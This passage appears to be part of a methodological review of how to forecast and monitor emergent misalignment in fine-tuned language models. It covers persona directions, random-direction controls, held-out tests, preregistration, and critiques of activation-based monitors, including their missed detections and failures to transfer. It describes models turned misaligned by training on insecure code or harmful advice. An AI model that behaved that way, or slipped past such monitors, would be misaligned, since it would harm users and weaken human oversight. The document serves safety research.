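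Persona shift is also a gain. Write $X$ for the trait score before fine-tuning and $Y$ for the score afterwards. If the two are unrelated across models and vary equally,

$$\mathrm{corr}(X,\,Y-X) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx -0.71$$

so the starting score would forecast the shift well with no information about the training data. Projection difference can benefit from the same effect, because it subtracts the projection of the model's own answers. A model that already shows the trait will tend to have both a smaller projection difference and a smaller shift. A study that compares several starting models should therefore include the starting score as a predictor. If every dataset goes to the same starting model, the starting score is a constant and the problem disappears.

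### Random directions and directions for other traits

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that random directions can predict a surprising amount. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice or insecure code, and a judge scored the answers' harmlessness from 0 to 100. Scores were much lower on some questions than on others, so they tested whether activations from before the fine-tuning could predict them.

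For question $i$, they took the activation $a_i$ on the question alone and computed $(a_i^\top d_j)^2$ for each of 150 random directions $d_j$. They fitted a Lasso regression, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to zero, and tested it on held-out questions. It explained 22% to 52% of the variance in the scores, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.47 to 0.72. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, which is 3 to 8 points lower than the error from guessing the mean. When the scores were shuffled, the regression explained none of the variance.

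These random directions have no specific meaning, but random projections roughly preserve the distances between points, so 150 of them retain much of what distinguishes one question from another, including its subject and wording. A question about explosives is more likely to get a harmful answer than one about pasta, and a regression can learn this without any representation of character. So even if a study found a correlation of 0.5 between how far questions lie along the evil direction and how bad their answers are after fine-tuning, that would be weak evidence that the persona mattered.

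The comparison is somewhat unfair to a named direction, because it supplies only one number and the regression could use 150. A fairer test would compare the named direction with one random direction at a time, or add it to the 150 and see whether the error falls. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a named direction, and they predicted differences between questions within one fine-tuned model, not between datasets.

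A study of datasets can instead calculate projection differences along a thousand random directions and see where the persona direction ranks. Some random directions may do well if the datasets fall into two groups. Suppose the group centres are three times as far apart as a typical dataset is from its own centre, datasets scatter equally in all dimensions, and the group alone determines the persona shift. Along a random direction, the gap between the centres is $3|z|$ within-group standard deviations, where $z$ is a standard normal variable, so over many datasets

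$$|r| = \frac{1.5\,|z|}{\sqrt{(1.5\,z)^2+1}}$$

The median is about 0.71, and about one random direction in six would exceed 0.9. Real activations don't scatter equally in all dimensions, so the team has to calculate these figures from its own data. (Random directions also serve as controls in steering experiments, but there they test an intervention and not a forecast.)

A direction for another trait is often harder to beat, because it comes from the same extraction method and also contrasts good behaviour with bad. If the apathy direction predicts changes in evil behaviour as well as the evil direction does, both may be detecting low-quality or hostile text. The scaffold in *Alignment Forecasting* had a similar problem. The reader's rating for one failure mode correlated at 0.97 with its highest rating for any failure mode, and removing either rating slightly improved the forecast. The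 benchmark therefore couldn't show whether it mattered to recognise a particular failure mode or only to recognise that the data were bad. A persona study can check for this by reporting how well every direction predicts every trait's shift.

### Forecasting movement without forecasting a trait

Nadaf's first-step forecast, which correlated with later movement at 0.77 to 0.80 across test prompts, shows how a high correlation can leave the trait itself unpredicted. The outcome is the log-probability margin between misaligned and aligned answers. Adam, the optimiser that Nadaf uses, changes every weight by nearly the same amount in its first step, so the step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient. For dataset $D$ with training loss $L_D$ and test prompt $i$ with margin $\mathcal{M}_i$, the predictor is

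$$R_i^D = \left\langle \nabla \mathcal{M}_i,\; -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L_D) \right\rangle$$

with both gradients taken before training. A positive value means that the first step moves the model towards the misaligned answer.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model three times on insecure code and three times on the educational version of the same code, and measured the margin at six points between steps 20 and 375. The correlation reached full strength by step 20 and hardly changed afterwards.

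To compare different kinds of training text, Nadaf divided each value by the lengths of the two vectors, which turns it into a cosine.

| Direction of the first step | Average cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code paired with the wrong prompts | 0.0317 |
| Benign chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Educational insecure code | 0.0179 |
| Random | 0.000003 |

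In a space of about ten billion weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to everything, so insecure code scores nearly 7,000 times higher than it does. A study that used only this control would have reported a very large effect. But benign chat scored higher than insecure code, and so did insecure code with mismatched prompts and answers, so a high score evidently doesn't mean that the data are bad.

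To see how prompts that move easily under any training can produce most of the correlation, suppose the first-step value and the later movement each have a part common to all datasets and a part specific to dataset $D$:

$$R_i^D = c_i + s_i^D, \qquad \Delta\mathcal{M}_i^D = m_i + t_i^D$$

If prompts with a large $c_i$ also have a large $m_i$, the correlation across prompts will be high even when $s$ does not help predict $t$. In Nadaf's experiment, the first-step values for insecure and educational code correlated at 0.99 across prompts. If the two sets of values had equal variance, the difference between them had only about 2% of that variance. Nadaf also reports that the values for one dataset predicted movement under the other nearly as well.

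To forecast a trait, the difference $R_i^{\text{insecure}} - R_i^{\text{educational}}$ would have to predict the difference in later movement, since subtraction cancels the parts common to both. The average margin rose by 39.5 after training on insecure code and by 35.0 after the educational version, which is the order the first step predicted. But chance alone would order two datasets correctly half the time, and the judge's scores put them in the opposite order. A persona direction could have the same problem if a study tests it across prompts. Adding each prompt's movement after a benign fine-tune as a simpler predictor would help show whether the direction predicts the trait or only movement that benign training also produces.

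### When reading the text is not enough

A predictor that reads the training text should be hardest to beat when the data mixes harmful and harmless examples, because the two are easy to tell apart. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and responses, with a method that uses the model's gradients. On a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, while the gradient method's AUC was 0.9171.

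The result was different when all the examples were bad. A model trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. When Paulo and colleagues retrained it without the 20% of examples that the gradient method ranked most influential, the rate fell to about 40%. Removing the 20% ranked least influential raised it to almost 55%. With WildGuard's ranking, removing the most harmful examples made no significant difference, and removing the least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. The length of an example and the model's loss on it predicted little.

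The gradient method needs answers from a model that is already misaligned, so it is not a forecast. But the experiment shows that similar-looking harmful examples can have different effects, and that a text classifier may miss much of the difference. The gradient ranking also worked best on the model that had produced it, whereas WildGuard's ranking is the same for every model.

When Chen and colleagues compared results within one dataset, their reader's ratings improved AUROC only from 0.841 to 0.842. They describe their forecaster as mostly estimating how hazardous a dataset is. Differences between datasets accounted for about 33% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models for 19%. Up to another 40% depended on the particular combination of model and dataset, although that figure includes noise. A persona direction comes from the target model's own activations, so it might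 capture some of this variation.

### The incremental test

To find out whether a direction adds anything, a team can fit two forecasts of the persona shift $y$. The first uses only the simpler predictors $z$, such as the base rate, the starting score and a reader's rating. The second adds the projection difference $\Delta p$:

$$\hat y_0 = \beta_0 + \beta^\top z, \qquad \hat y_1 = \beta_0' + \beta'^\top z + \gamma\,\Delta p$$

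The team fits both on the same training cases and compares their errors on the same held-out cases:

$$G = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y_1)^2}{\sum (y-\hat y_0)^2}$$

If $G$ is 0.10, adding the direction reduces the squared error by 10%. If $G$ is zero or negative, the direction didn't help.

The effect appears in the earlier example of eight datasets, where projection difference correlated with persona shift at 0.99. The errors below come from leaving out one dataset at a time.

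| Forecast based on | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| The average shift of the other datasets | 43.5 |
| Projection difference | 8.4 |
| Whether the data display the trait | 3.0 |
| Both projection difference and whether the data display the trait | 3.0 |

The direction beats a constant guess easily, but it adds nothing for someone who has already looked at the files, so $G$ is zero.

Chen and colleagues make the same kind of comparison, but with a reader's rating instead of the direction. Adding the rating to the base rate and starting score lowered the Brier score by about 10%, from 0.148 to 0.133. The next comparison would add a persona direction to those three inputs.

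The number of datasets limits this test more than the number of simpler predictors does. If the direction still correlates with the shift at 0.5 after controlling for three simpler predictors, a conventional test of the added coefficient would need about 32 independent datasets to detect the relationship 80% of the time. If the remaining correlation were 0.3, it would need about 88. Improvements in held-out error can be even harder to establish, because a small test set gives an imprecise estimate of the error.

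A gain near zero can also mean that two predictors contain the same information. In *Alignment Forecasting*, removing either of the reader's two ratings did not hurt prediction, but removing both lowered AUROC from 0.797 to 0.736. A direction that overlaps with a reader's rating could look useless for the same reason. The team should also report how well the direction and the rating each predict without the other. If they do equally well, a developer might prefer the direction because it takes less compute.

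## Testing the prediction on new datasets, traits and models

Even if a persona direction predicts better than the simpler predictors, the researchers have shown this only for one collection of datasets, and usually on one model. A developer would use the direction on data that nobody has trained on yet, perhaps with a newer model. A held-out test uses cases that played no part in any of the researchers' choices. It can show whether the forecast remains accurate on new cases, but only on the kinds of cases held out.

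### What a team can hold out

In the table, the calibration cases are the ones the team uses to fit its forecast.

| Held out | Claim that success supports | How the test can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation questions | The forecast covers other questions put to the same fine-tuned models | Rewordings of one question fall on both sides |
| Datasets | It covers new training data of a similar kind | Other runs on the same dataset stay in the calibration cases |
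| Traits | The extraction method works for more than one lucky direction | The team chose the layer using every trait |
| Training methods | It survives a change such as LoRA to full fine-tuning | The team resets the threshold after seeing results from the new method |
| Model families | It covers models for which the team has no fine-tuning results | A sibling of the held-out model stays in the calibration cases |

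Success in one row doesn't imply success in another. Zhang and colleagues' forecast of harmlessness scores, for example, covers new questions but not new datasets.

Studies that fine-tune several models on several datasets need to choose their held-out cases with particular care. If a team fine-tunes five models on each of eight datasets and holds out ten of the 40 results at random, nearly every held-out dataset will also appear among the calibration cases, paired with a different model. A forecaster could then do well just by remembering which datasets had bad effects. Holding out whole datasets prevents this. A stricter test holds out models and datasets together, as Chen and colleagues did in *Alignment Forecasting*.

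Zeng and colleagues list 53 traits, including 17 for clinical settings and nine for agents, so there are plenty to hold out. But traits don't change independently. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted seven trait directions, including harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy, from four open models before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on several datasets and measured how far each had moved along the seven directions. A single combination of the seven accounted for 78.6% of the variation in these movements. One combination still accounted for 67% to 98% after they corrected for overlap between the directions. Testing seven traits on eight datasets therefore provides far fewer than 56 independent tests.

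### Choosing the layer without the held-out dataset

If a team uses all eight of its datasets to choose the layer or the sign, cross-validating its forecast over those datasets is still circular, because each held-out dataset has already influenced that choice.

Choosing only the sign this way can do noticeable harm. If a direction has no relation to the shifts, its expected correlation with them is zero. A team that sees all eight results and then decides which end of the direction means "more evil" will always report a positive correlation. Under the normal assumptions used earlier, the average it reports is

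$$E|r| = \frac{\int_0^1 r(1-r^2)^2\,dr}{\int_0^1 (1-r^2)^2\,dr} = \frac{1/6}{8/15} \approx 0.31$$

Searching over layers as well inflates the correlation further. A nested procedure prevents both problems:

1. Set aside one dataset, along with every run, random seed and checkpoint that used it and any near-copy of it.
2. Among the other seven, leave out one at a time. For each candidate layer and token position, fit a line to the remaining six and record the error on the one left out.
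3. Choose the candidate with the smallest average error and refit its line to all seven. The fitted slope determines the sign.
4. Predict the shift for the dataset set aside in step 1.
5. Start again with a different dataset set aside, until each has had its turn.

With 28 layers and one token position, this takes about 1,600 straight-line fits and no extra fine-tuning.

The team should compare the squared error of the eight predictions with the error from guessing that each dataset's shift equals the mean of the other seven. Correlating the predictions with the outcomes is misleading because leaving out a dataset with a large shift lowers the mean of the rest. Predictions that consist only of that mean therefore correlate with the outcomes at exactly −1, and reversing their sign would give a perfect correlation from a predictor with no information.

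The inner loop is unnecessary for any choice that doesn't use the fine-tuned models. Nghiem and colleagues chose each model's layer by steering the original model and looking for a strong effect on coherent text. They then fitted a regression on four datasets to estimate the misalignment rate at each training checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) from the checkpoint's movement along the seven directions. They tested the resulting monitor, which raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds 6%, on three other datasets.

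They tried three kinds of regression. On the held-out datasets, a random forest missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe ones. Gradient boosting missed 2.3% with 11.6% false alarms, and ridge regression missed 16.6% with 21.1% false alarms. The paper reports all three, but its abstract gives only the random forest's figures, which were the best. A stricter test would have chosen one regression using the calibration data and reported that one's held-out result. Most of the rival predictors got the same advantage, since the paper shows each at its best held-out setting. The exception was a predictor that used a single evil direction, extracted by the usual method. They chose its regression using the calibration data, and it missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 25.5% of safe ones.

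### Counting datasets instead of responses

A study that fine-tunes on eight datasets and scores 1,000 responses from each model has 8,000 scores but only eight cases for testing whether projection difference predicts persona shift, because each dataset gives one projection difference and one shift. Scoring more responses makes the estimate of each shift more precise but doesn't show how a ninth dataset would shift the persona. Nadaf similarly counts each prompt once, however many answers the model gives to it, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another.

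Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds helps only a little. If $n$ runs come in groups of $m$, and runs in the same group correlate at $\rho$, they are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Three seeds for each of eight datasets give 24 runs. If runs on the same dataset correlate at 0.9, those 24 are worth about 8.6.

Eight cases leave a great deal of uncertainty, even when the correlation is high. The usual interval for a correlation uses Fisher's transformation, $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which is roughly normal with standard error $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For a correlation of 0.90 from eight datasets:

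$$z = 1.472, \qquad 1.472 \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.596 \text{ to } 2.349$$

Converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.98, so the direction might explain anywhere from 28% to 96% of the variance in persona shifts. Counting the 24 runs as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 0.78 to 0.96. The team would need about 31 datasets to raise the lower limit to 0.80. The calculation also assumes normally distributed values, which a mixture of villainous and ordinary datasets wouldn't produce.

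A developer would care more about how accurately the shift on the next dataset can be predicted than about the correlation. If the eight persona shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% prediction interval for a ninth dataset with an average projection difference is about 24 points either side of the forecast, compared with about 50 points if the direction isn't used. Using the direction roughly halves the interval, but a forecast of 30 points would still have a range of about 6 to 54, which includes both slight and severe changes.

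Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on 468 checkpoints from only 36 training runs, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole runs. This gave an interval of 0.4% to 3.6% for the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor missed. Even 36 overstates the sample size for a claim about new datasets, because the runs combine just three datasets with four models and three seeds. One dataset, number sequences with sinister associations, did not misalign any of the models. All 24 dangerous runs therefore came from two datasets, risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice.

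They later checked how much this similarity mattered. When they removed all the harmful-advice datasets from an enlarged calibration set, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed a dataset of reckless sports advice, it missed 68%. The monitor therefore needed calibration examples of fine-tuning that had caused substantial misalignment, but those examples didn't have to be on the same subject.

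It also detects misalignment rather than forecasting it, because it needs activations from a model already in training. In four of the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four.

### From the trained subject to other subjects

Mukherjee and colleagues use a straight line on the probit scale to predict a trait's rate in other subjects from its rate in the training subject. They tested that line on models they had left out of the calibration. They trained their five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine, and varied the learning rate (the size of each weight update) across six orders of magnitude, so that some models barely changed and others changed drastically.

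Legal sycophancy and both kinds of unsafe advice gave 14 pairs of training and test subjects. For every pair, a line fitted to the pooled runs from all five models had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9, and for unsafe advice about medicine and home repairs it was 0.97. Changes in learning rate, weight decay or training length mostly shifted a model to a different point on the same line.

They then left out all the runs from one model, fitted the line to the other four, and used it to predict the omitted model's rates in other subjects. With medical sycophancy included, there were 18 pairs of subjects and 90 tests. The median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Leaving out both sizes of Qwen2.5 together, so that neither was predicted from the other, lowered the medians only slightly, to 0.65 and 0.92. Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice had a negative $R^2$, but none of the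 40 on sycophancy did.

The pooled figure is higher partly because every model helped to fit the line that describes it. The two figures also compare errors with different amounts of variation. For a held-out model, if $b$ is the average error in the line's predictions, $s$ the scatter of the errors around that average, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the model's actual rates, all on the probit scale, then

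$$R^2_{\text{held-out}} = 1 - \frac{b^2+s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $s = 0.2$, $R^2$ is 0.87 if $\sigma$ is 1 but −2.25 if $\sigma$ is 0.2, even though the errors are equally large. Pooling models whose rates differ widely makes the variation large, while rates within a single model may vary much less.

The worst result, for OLMo-3-7B, trained on sports and tested on cooking, is an example. $R^2$ was −6.81, so the squared error was nearly eight times that of always guessing the model's own average rate. Yet the typical error was only 14.3 percentage points, compared with a median of 10.1 across the tests on unsafe advice. OLMo's unsafe-cooking rate hardly varied, so even a moderate error was large relative to that variation.

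The median error for sycophancy was 9.9 points, almost the same as for unsafe advice, so differences in variation probably also explain much of the gap between 0.67 and 0.94. Sycophancy spread so readily that rates in other subjects varied about as much as rates in the training subject. Unsafe advice spread less, so there was less variation to predict. But models also differ in ways that a shared line can't capture. For sports training and medical questions, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

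The line depends on which layers the fine-tuning changes. Training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 from medicine to home repairs, compared with 0.37 for the last three. LoRA and full fine-tuning differed much less, by at most 0.13 across five subjects in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The line also depends on the rubric used to judge the answers. Of the same 547,156 answers, 25.4% were classified as unsafe under the study's own rubric and 4.3% under Betley's. The relation was roughly linear under either rubric, but a rate measured with one can't be used with a line fitted with the other.

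The line requires a rate measured after fine-tuning, so a developer could use it to avoid testing every other subject, but not to decide whether to train on a dataset. A persona direction could in principle be used before training to forecast the rate in the training subject, and the line would then give the rates in the others. The errors of both steps would combine, and the forecast would need its own held-out test.

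### Calibration that looks like transfer

Teams often adjust a forecast using some results from a new model before applying it to that model. The original forecast can then seem to transfer even if it contributed nothing to the adjusted forecast's accuracy.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They used persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a certain kind of person, rather than persona directions. They changed one attribute of the person at a time, such as risk tolerance, and measured the effect on the model's preference between two answers. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of models, each pair consisting of a base model and a version with further training.

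Let $x$ be an attribute's effect in the base model and $y$ its effect in the trained version. The simplest prediction multiplies every effect by the same number, $\hat y = g x$. A more detailed one uses a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question. Zhou and colleagues fitted both on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. The detailed prediction did better in six of the seven model pairs, but when Zhou and colleagues accounted for uncertainty in the fitting and for testing seven pairs, the improvement was significant only for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5.

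They then took the detailed pattern from one pair of models and used it to predict another:

$$\hat y = \beta\, g_{\text{source}}\, x$$

Here $g_{\text{source}}$ is the borrowed multiplier for that attribute and type of question, and $\beta$ is an overall strength fitted on the new pair. This did worse than the single shared multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers, and significantly worse in 29. Fitting two numbers to the new data instead of one, in the form $\hat y = (u + v\,g_{\text{source}})x$, removed the significant losses but did not significantly improve on the shared multiplier.

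The borrowed patterns could have looked successful without the shared multiplier as a comparison. In OLMo-3, the shared multiplier predicted about 64% of the squared size of the effects. Borrowed patterns with one fitted strength predicted 1.8 percentage points less on average, so they would still have predicted roughly 62%. Nearly all of that 62% came from the new model's own base effects and the strength fitted to them, not from the borrowed pattern.

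Similarity between patterns is no better evidence. In a related test of prompt wording, the multipliers before and after rewording correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but the correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once Zhou and colleagues subtracted the shared average multiplier.

The study covers forced choices between two answers, and its seven pairs aren't independent, since two share a base model and all share the same questions. But its comparison would suit persona directions well. Suppose a team combines several directions, learns their weights $w_t$ on one model, and adjusts the forecast to a new one:

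$$\hat y = u + v\sum_t w_t\,\Delta p_t$$

If a study fits $u$ and $v$ on some of the new model's fine-tunes, it should compare its forecast with one that uses equal weights and is adjusted in the same way. Only an improvement over equal weights would show that the learned weights had transferred.

When Nghiem and colleagues applied the trait monitor without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint and ridge regression missed 34.5%. After they refitted the random forest on that model's own fine-tunes, it missed 16.4%. The method can therefore produce a reasonably good monitor for a new model, but the original monitor did not transfer to the Qwen model. It did transfer well to Phi-4, which is of similar size.

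Changing the training method had a milder effect. Monitors with a threshold calibrated on LoRA runs still ranked checkpoints from full fine-tuning well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at that threshold. Full fine-tuning moved the models as far within ten steps as LoRA did in about sixty, so the same movement no longer indicated the same amount of misalignment.

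### Whether the direction still measures the trait

All these tests keep the persona direction fixed and assume that it continues to represent the same trait. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 paper, casts doubt on that assumption. Researchers usually extract trait directions while the model is acting as its default assistant. This study also extracted them while the model was prompted to play other personas, and found that the direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, varied with the persona. These differences corresponded to differences in how well steering and detection worked. Fine-tuning that changes a model's character might alter its trait directions in a similar way, although the study changed personas with prompts, not training.

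If so, measurements of movement after training become hard to interpret. Let $v$ be the original direction and $v'$ the direction that represents the trait in the fine-tuned model, both of length one. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations by $s$ along $v'$, plus some unrelated change $w$. The movement measured along the original direction is then

$$v^\top(s\,v' + w) = s\,(v^\top v') + v^\top w$$

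If there is no unrelated change, a model that moves by 10 along a direction whose cosine with the original is 0.5 scores 5. A model that moves by 7 along a direction with a cosine of 0.9 scores 6.3, so the measurement ranks the two models in the wrong order.

A forecast from the training data is less exposed to this problem, because neither the projection difference nor the behaviour score depends on what $v$ represents in the fine-tuned model. But the training responses may be in a villain's voice, and processing them might change the original model's trait directions as a persona prompt does. A team could check this without fine-tuning by extracting the direction again under a persona that matches the training data and seeing whether the datasets keep their order.

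Some directions also appear to remain useful when a model's character changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that tracks which tasks the model prefers, even when prompts change those preferences. The researchers trained this direction to predict the model's choices, which may make it more robust than one computed by contrasting two sets of responses. Based on four traits, Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that persona directions are informative across stages of training.

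The monitor from Nghiem and colleagues also worked well with directions fixed before fine-tuning, as long as the model started out aligned. It failed when the model was already misaligned before fine-tuning, and recalibration didn't make it comparably reliable. The directions may have changed meaning, or the model may have had less room to move further along them. To tell these explanations apart, a team could have an independent judge sort the misaligned model's responses by trait and check whether the original directions still separate them.

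## Fixing the prediction before the results exist

A held-out test limits which cases a team may use, but not how many analyses it can run on them. Suppose a team sets aside eight datasets and tests seven persona directions against two outcomes, the average trait score and the percentage of misaligned answers. If no direction predicts anything and the 14 tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or about 51%. A paper could then report only the successful test, truthfully call it held-out, and omit the other 13.

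Preregistration addresses this problem. Before the results exist, researchers write a dated record of the prediction, the analysis and what would count as failure. Readers can then compare the record with the paper, count the planned tests, and ask about any that are missing.

### What the record has to contain

The record should fix every choice that could change the result. The invented entries below show how a team might fill one in for sycophancy, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the starting model.

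| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Direction | One file, extracted from the original model, with its hash |
| Layer and tokens | Layer 24, averaged over the response |
| Sign | A higher projection difference means a larger rise in sycophancy |
| Datasets | 32 listed files, none written to display sycophancy, each with its projection difference |
| Training recipe | LoRA at rank 32, learning rate $10^{-5}$, one epoch, three seeds per dataset |
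| Outcome | Average sycophancy score on 100 listed questions, minus the original model's score |
| Judge and rubric | A named model version from another developer, with a separately written rubric |
| Rival predictor | A named language model's sycophancy rating of each dataset, made from the text alone |
| Exclusions | Drop a run only if more than half its answers score below 50 for coherence |
| Statistic | Correlation between projection difference and persona shift, controlling for the rival's rating |
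| Failure | A value below 0.30 |

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the string. The hash lets a team prove later that it used the same direction, without having to publish the direction at first. Listing the 32 projection differences in the record is even more useful, because later changes to the layer, token position or sign then can't alter the forecast.

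With $x$ for projection difference, $y$ for persona shift and $z$ for the rival's rating, the statistic is the partial correlation

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose projection difference and the rival's rating each correlate with the shift at 0.6. If the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.32 and the direction narrowly passes. If they correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.25 and the direction fails, even though projection difference still has an ordinary correlation of 0.6 with the shift.

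The cut-off of 0.30 is the value a one-sided 5% test requires with 32 datasets. The team can use a one-sided test because it committed to the sign of the correlation in advance. A two-sided test would require about 0.36. If the true partial correlation is 0.5, a study of this size would pass about nine times in ten, so a failure would be evidence against a correlation that large.

Without the failure line, almost any result can count as encouraging. A team that found a correlation of 0.2 might call it a promising trend, or notice that the correlation was higher among the medical datasets. The exclusion rule prevents a similar problem. Models sometimes break during fine-tuning, and a team that decides which ones to drop after seeing their scores can improve the correlation without changing the forecast.

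### Selected questions and preregistered questions

The choice of evaluation questions can change the result a great deal. Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected and 6% on a broader set of 48, which Nadaf says they had preregistered.

This gap shows that a misalignment rate means little without the questions that produced it. The 20% may still be repeatable, because some questions may reliably draw out more misalignment than others, and selecting those would give a high rate every time. Luck could also contribute, since a question may look revealing because the model happened to answer it badly in that test.

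A rough calculation suggests that luck would be the smaller part. Suppose all 48 questions had a true rate of 6%, and a team sampled 100 answers to each and kept the eight worst. Those eight would average just under 10% by chance, far below 20%. Putting the selected questions to newly fine-tuned models tests this directly, because a rate raised by luck should fall. Drake and Eberstadt did this when they repeated one of the original experiments, on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They found a rate of 6.6% among coherent answers (95% interval 4.3% to 10.1%), compared with the 4.7% that Betley and colleagues had reported for that model. The rate didn't fall, but this is weak evidence about the 20%, which came from GPT-4o.

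The contrast also isn't direct evidence about persona directions, because Betley and colleagues registered a set of questions, not a forecast from activations. If a study puts the same questions to every fine-tuned model, an unusually revealing set may raise all the rates without changing the correlation. But it would affect forecasts of the rate itself and alarms that go off at a fixed percentage. Nadaf therefore names the question set with every rate and never compares rates from different sets.

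### An order measured after training

In their list of contributions, Drake and Eberstadt write that a probe "prospectively orders" four datasets by how much misalignment they cause. The probe measures whether moving the model along the persona direction would make its training data easier to fit. Let $L_D(\theta, \epsilon)$ be the average training loss on dataset $D$ for a model with weights $\theta$, after the researchers add $\epsilon$ times the persona direction to its activations. The probe is the slope

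$$g_D(\theta) = \left.\frac{\partial L_D(\theta,\epsilon)}{\partial \epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}$$

A negative slope means a small push towards the misaligned persona lowers the loss. Drake and Eberstadt argue that the model will then tend to adopt the persona as a shortcut during training.

For each dataset, the table lists the size of the slope, the percentage of misaligned answers after full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, and a separate rating of how openly harmful the training text is.

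| Dataset | Size of slope | Misaligned answers | Rated harmfulness of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% | 38.1 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% | 66.1 |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% | 53.1 |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% | 48.0 |

The slope puts all four datasets in the right order. The harmfulness rating puts the three advice datasets in exactly the reverse order, so the probe measures more than how bad the text looks.

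However, Drake and Eberstadt calculated these slopes on models they had already fine-tuned. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta_D$ the model after training on $D$, the table contains $g_D(\theta_D)$, whereas a forecast would need $g_D(\theta_0)$. They correctly say in the abstract that they measured the slope at the trained solution, and they class the result as "proposed, not validated" in an appendix table. Anyone who can compute the probe can already ask the fine-tuned model the eight evaluation questions, so the word "prospectively" is wrong in its ordinary sense.

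Drake and Eberstadt report slopes at the starting point of the 32-billion-parameter model for only two datasets, −0.52 for insecure code and −0.37 for secure code. These slopes alone would forecast misalignment poorly. Secure code has about 70% of insecure code's slope but causes almost no misalignment. The starting slope is also the same whichever training method comes next, yet insecure code caused far more misalignment with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this difference to the method's capacity, so a forecast based on their account would have to combine the slope with some measure of capacity.

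Even a true forecast of this order would be modest evidence. Four datasets can come in $4! = 24$ orders, so a guess is right once in 24 tries. If a team tried five independent probes, the chance that at least one would give a perfect order is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{23}{24}\right)^5 \approx 0.19$$

Drake and Eberstadt don't report trying five, but one alternative, the harmfulness rating, failed. They had also found that full fine-tuning on insecure code caused almost no misalignment. That put insecure code at the bottom and left only the three advice datasets to order, which a random guess would get right one time in six. Each slope comes from a single training run, so it is unclear whether the gap between 0.130 and 0.150 would appear again with a new seed.

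A result from a smaller model shows why the failure line matters. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice made about 24% of its answers misaligned, but the slope after training was only 0.013. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the smaller model becomes misaligned by a more direct route that doesn't need the shortcut. They also warn that slopes from models of different sizes aren't comparable. Both points may be right, but an account that allows a high misalignment rate with either a large or a small slope is hard to refute. A registration would have had to state beforehand which result counted against the account.

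Their account includes one prediction they hadn't tested, that LoRA fine-tuning on bad medical advice will cause broad misalignment. The prediction isn't risky, because other researchers had already published a misaligned Qwen2.5 model made that way, which Nadaf uses.

### Thresholds without a date

Nadaf calls the persona subspace a "pre-registered object" and describes some thresholds as fixed in advance. "Pre-registered" seems to mean only that Nadaf extracted the subspace before any fine-tuning on harmful data. Registering a forecast also requires recording how the researcher expects the subspace to behave and which result would count against that expectation.

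Nadaf set two thresholds for whether persona is distinct from writing style. The first limited the overlap between persona and style to 0.30, and the measured overlap was 0.182. The second required the persona subspaces from different subject areas to overlap one another at least twice as much as persona overlaps style, and the measured ratio was 2.8. Both results pass, but cut-offs of 0.15 and 3 would have seemed just as reasonable, and the results would have failed both. It therefore matters whether the thresholds were set before the overlaps were measured.

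The order also matters for the choice of test. A dated record could show whether Nadaf planned from the start to test how far the persona subspaces lie inside the style subspaces, or chose that test after finding that the style subspaces overlapped one another more than the persona subspaces did.

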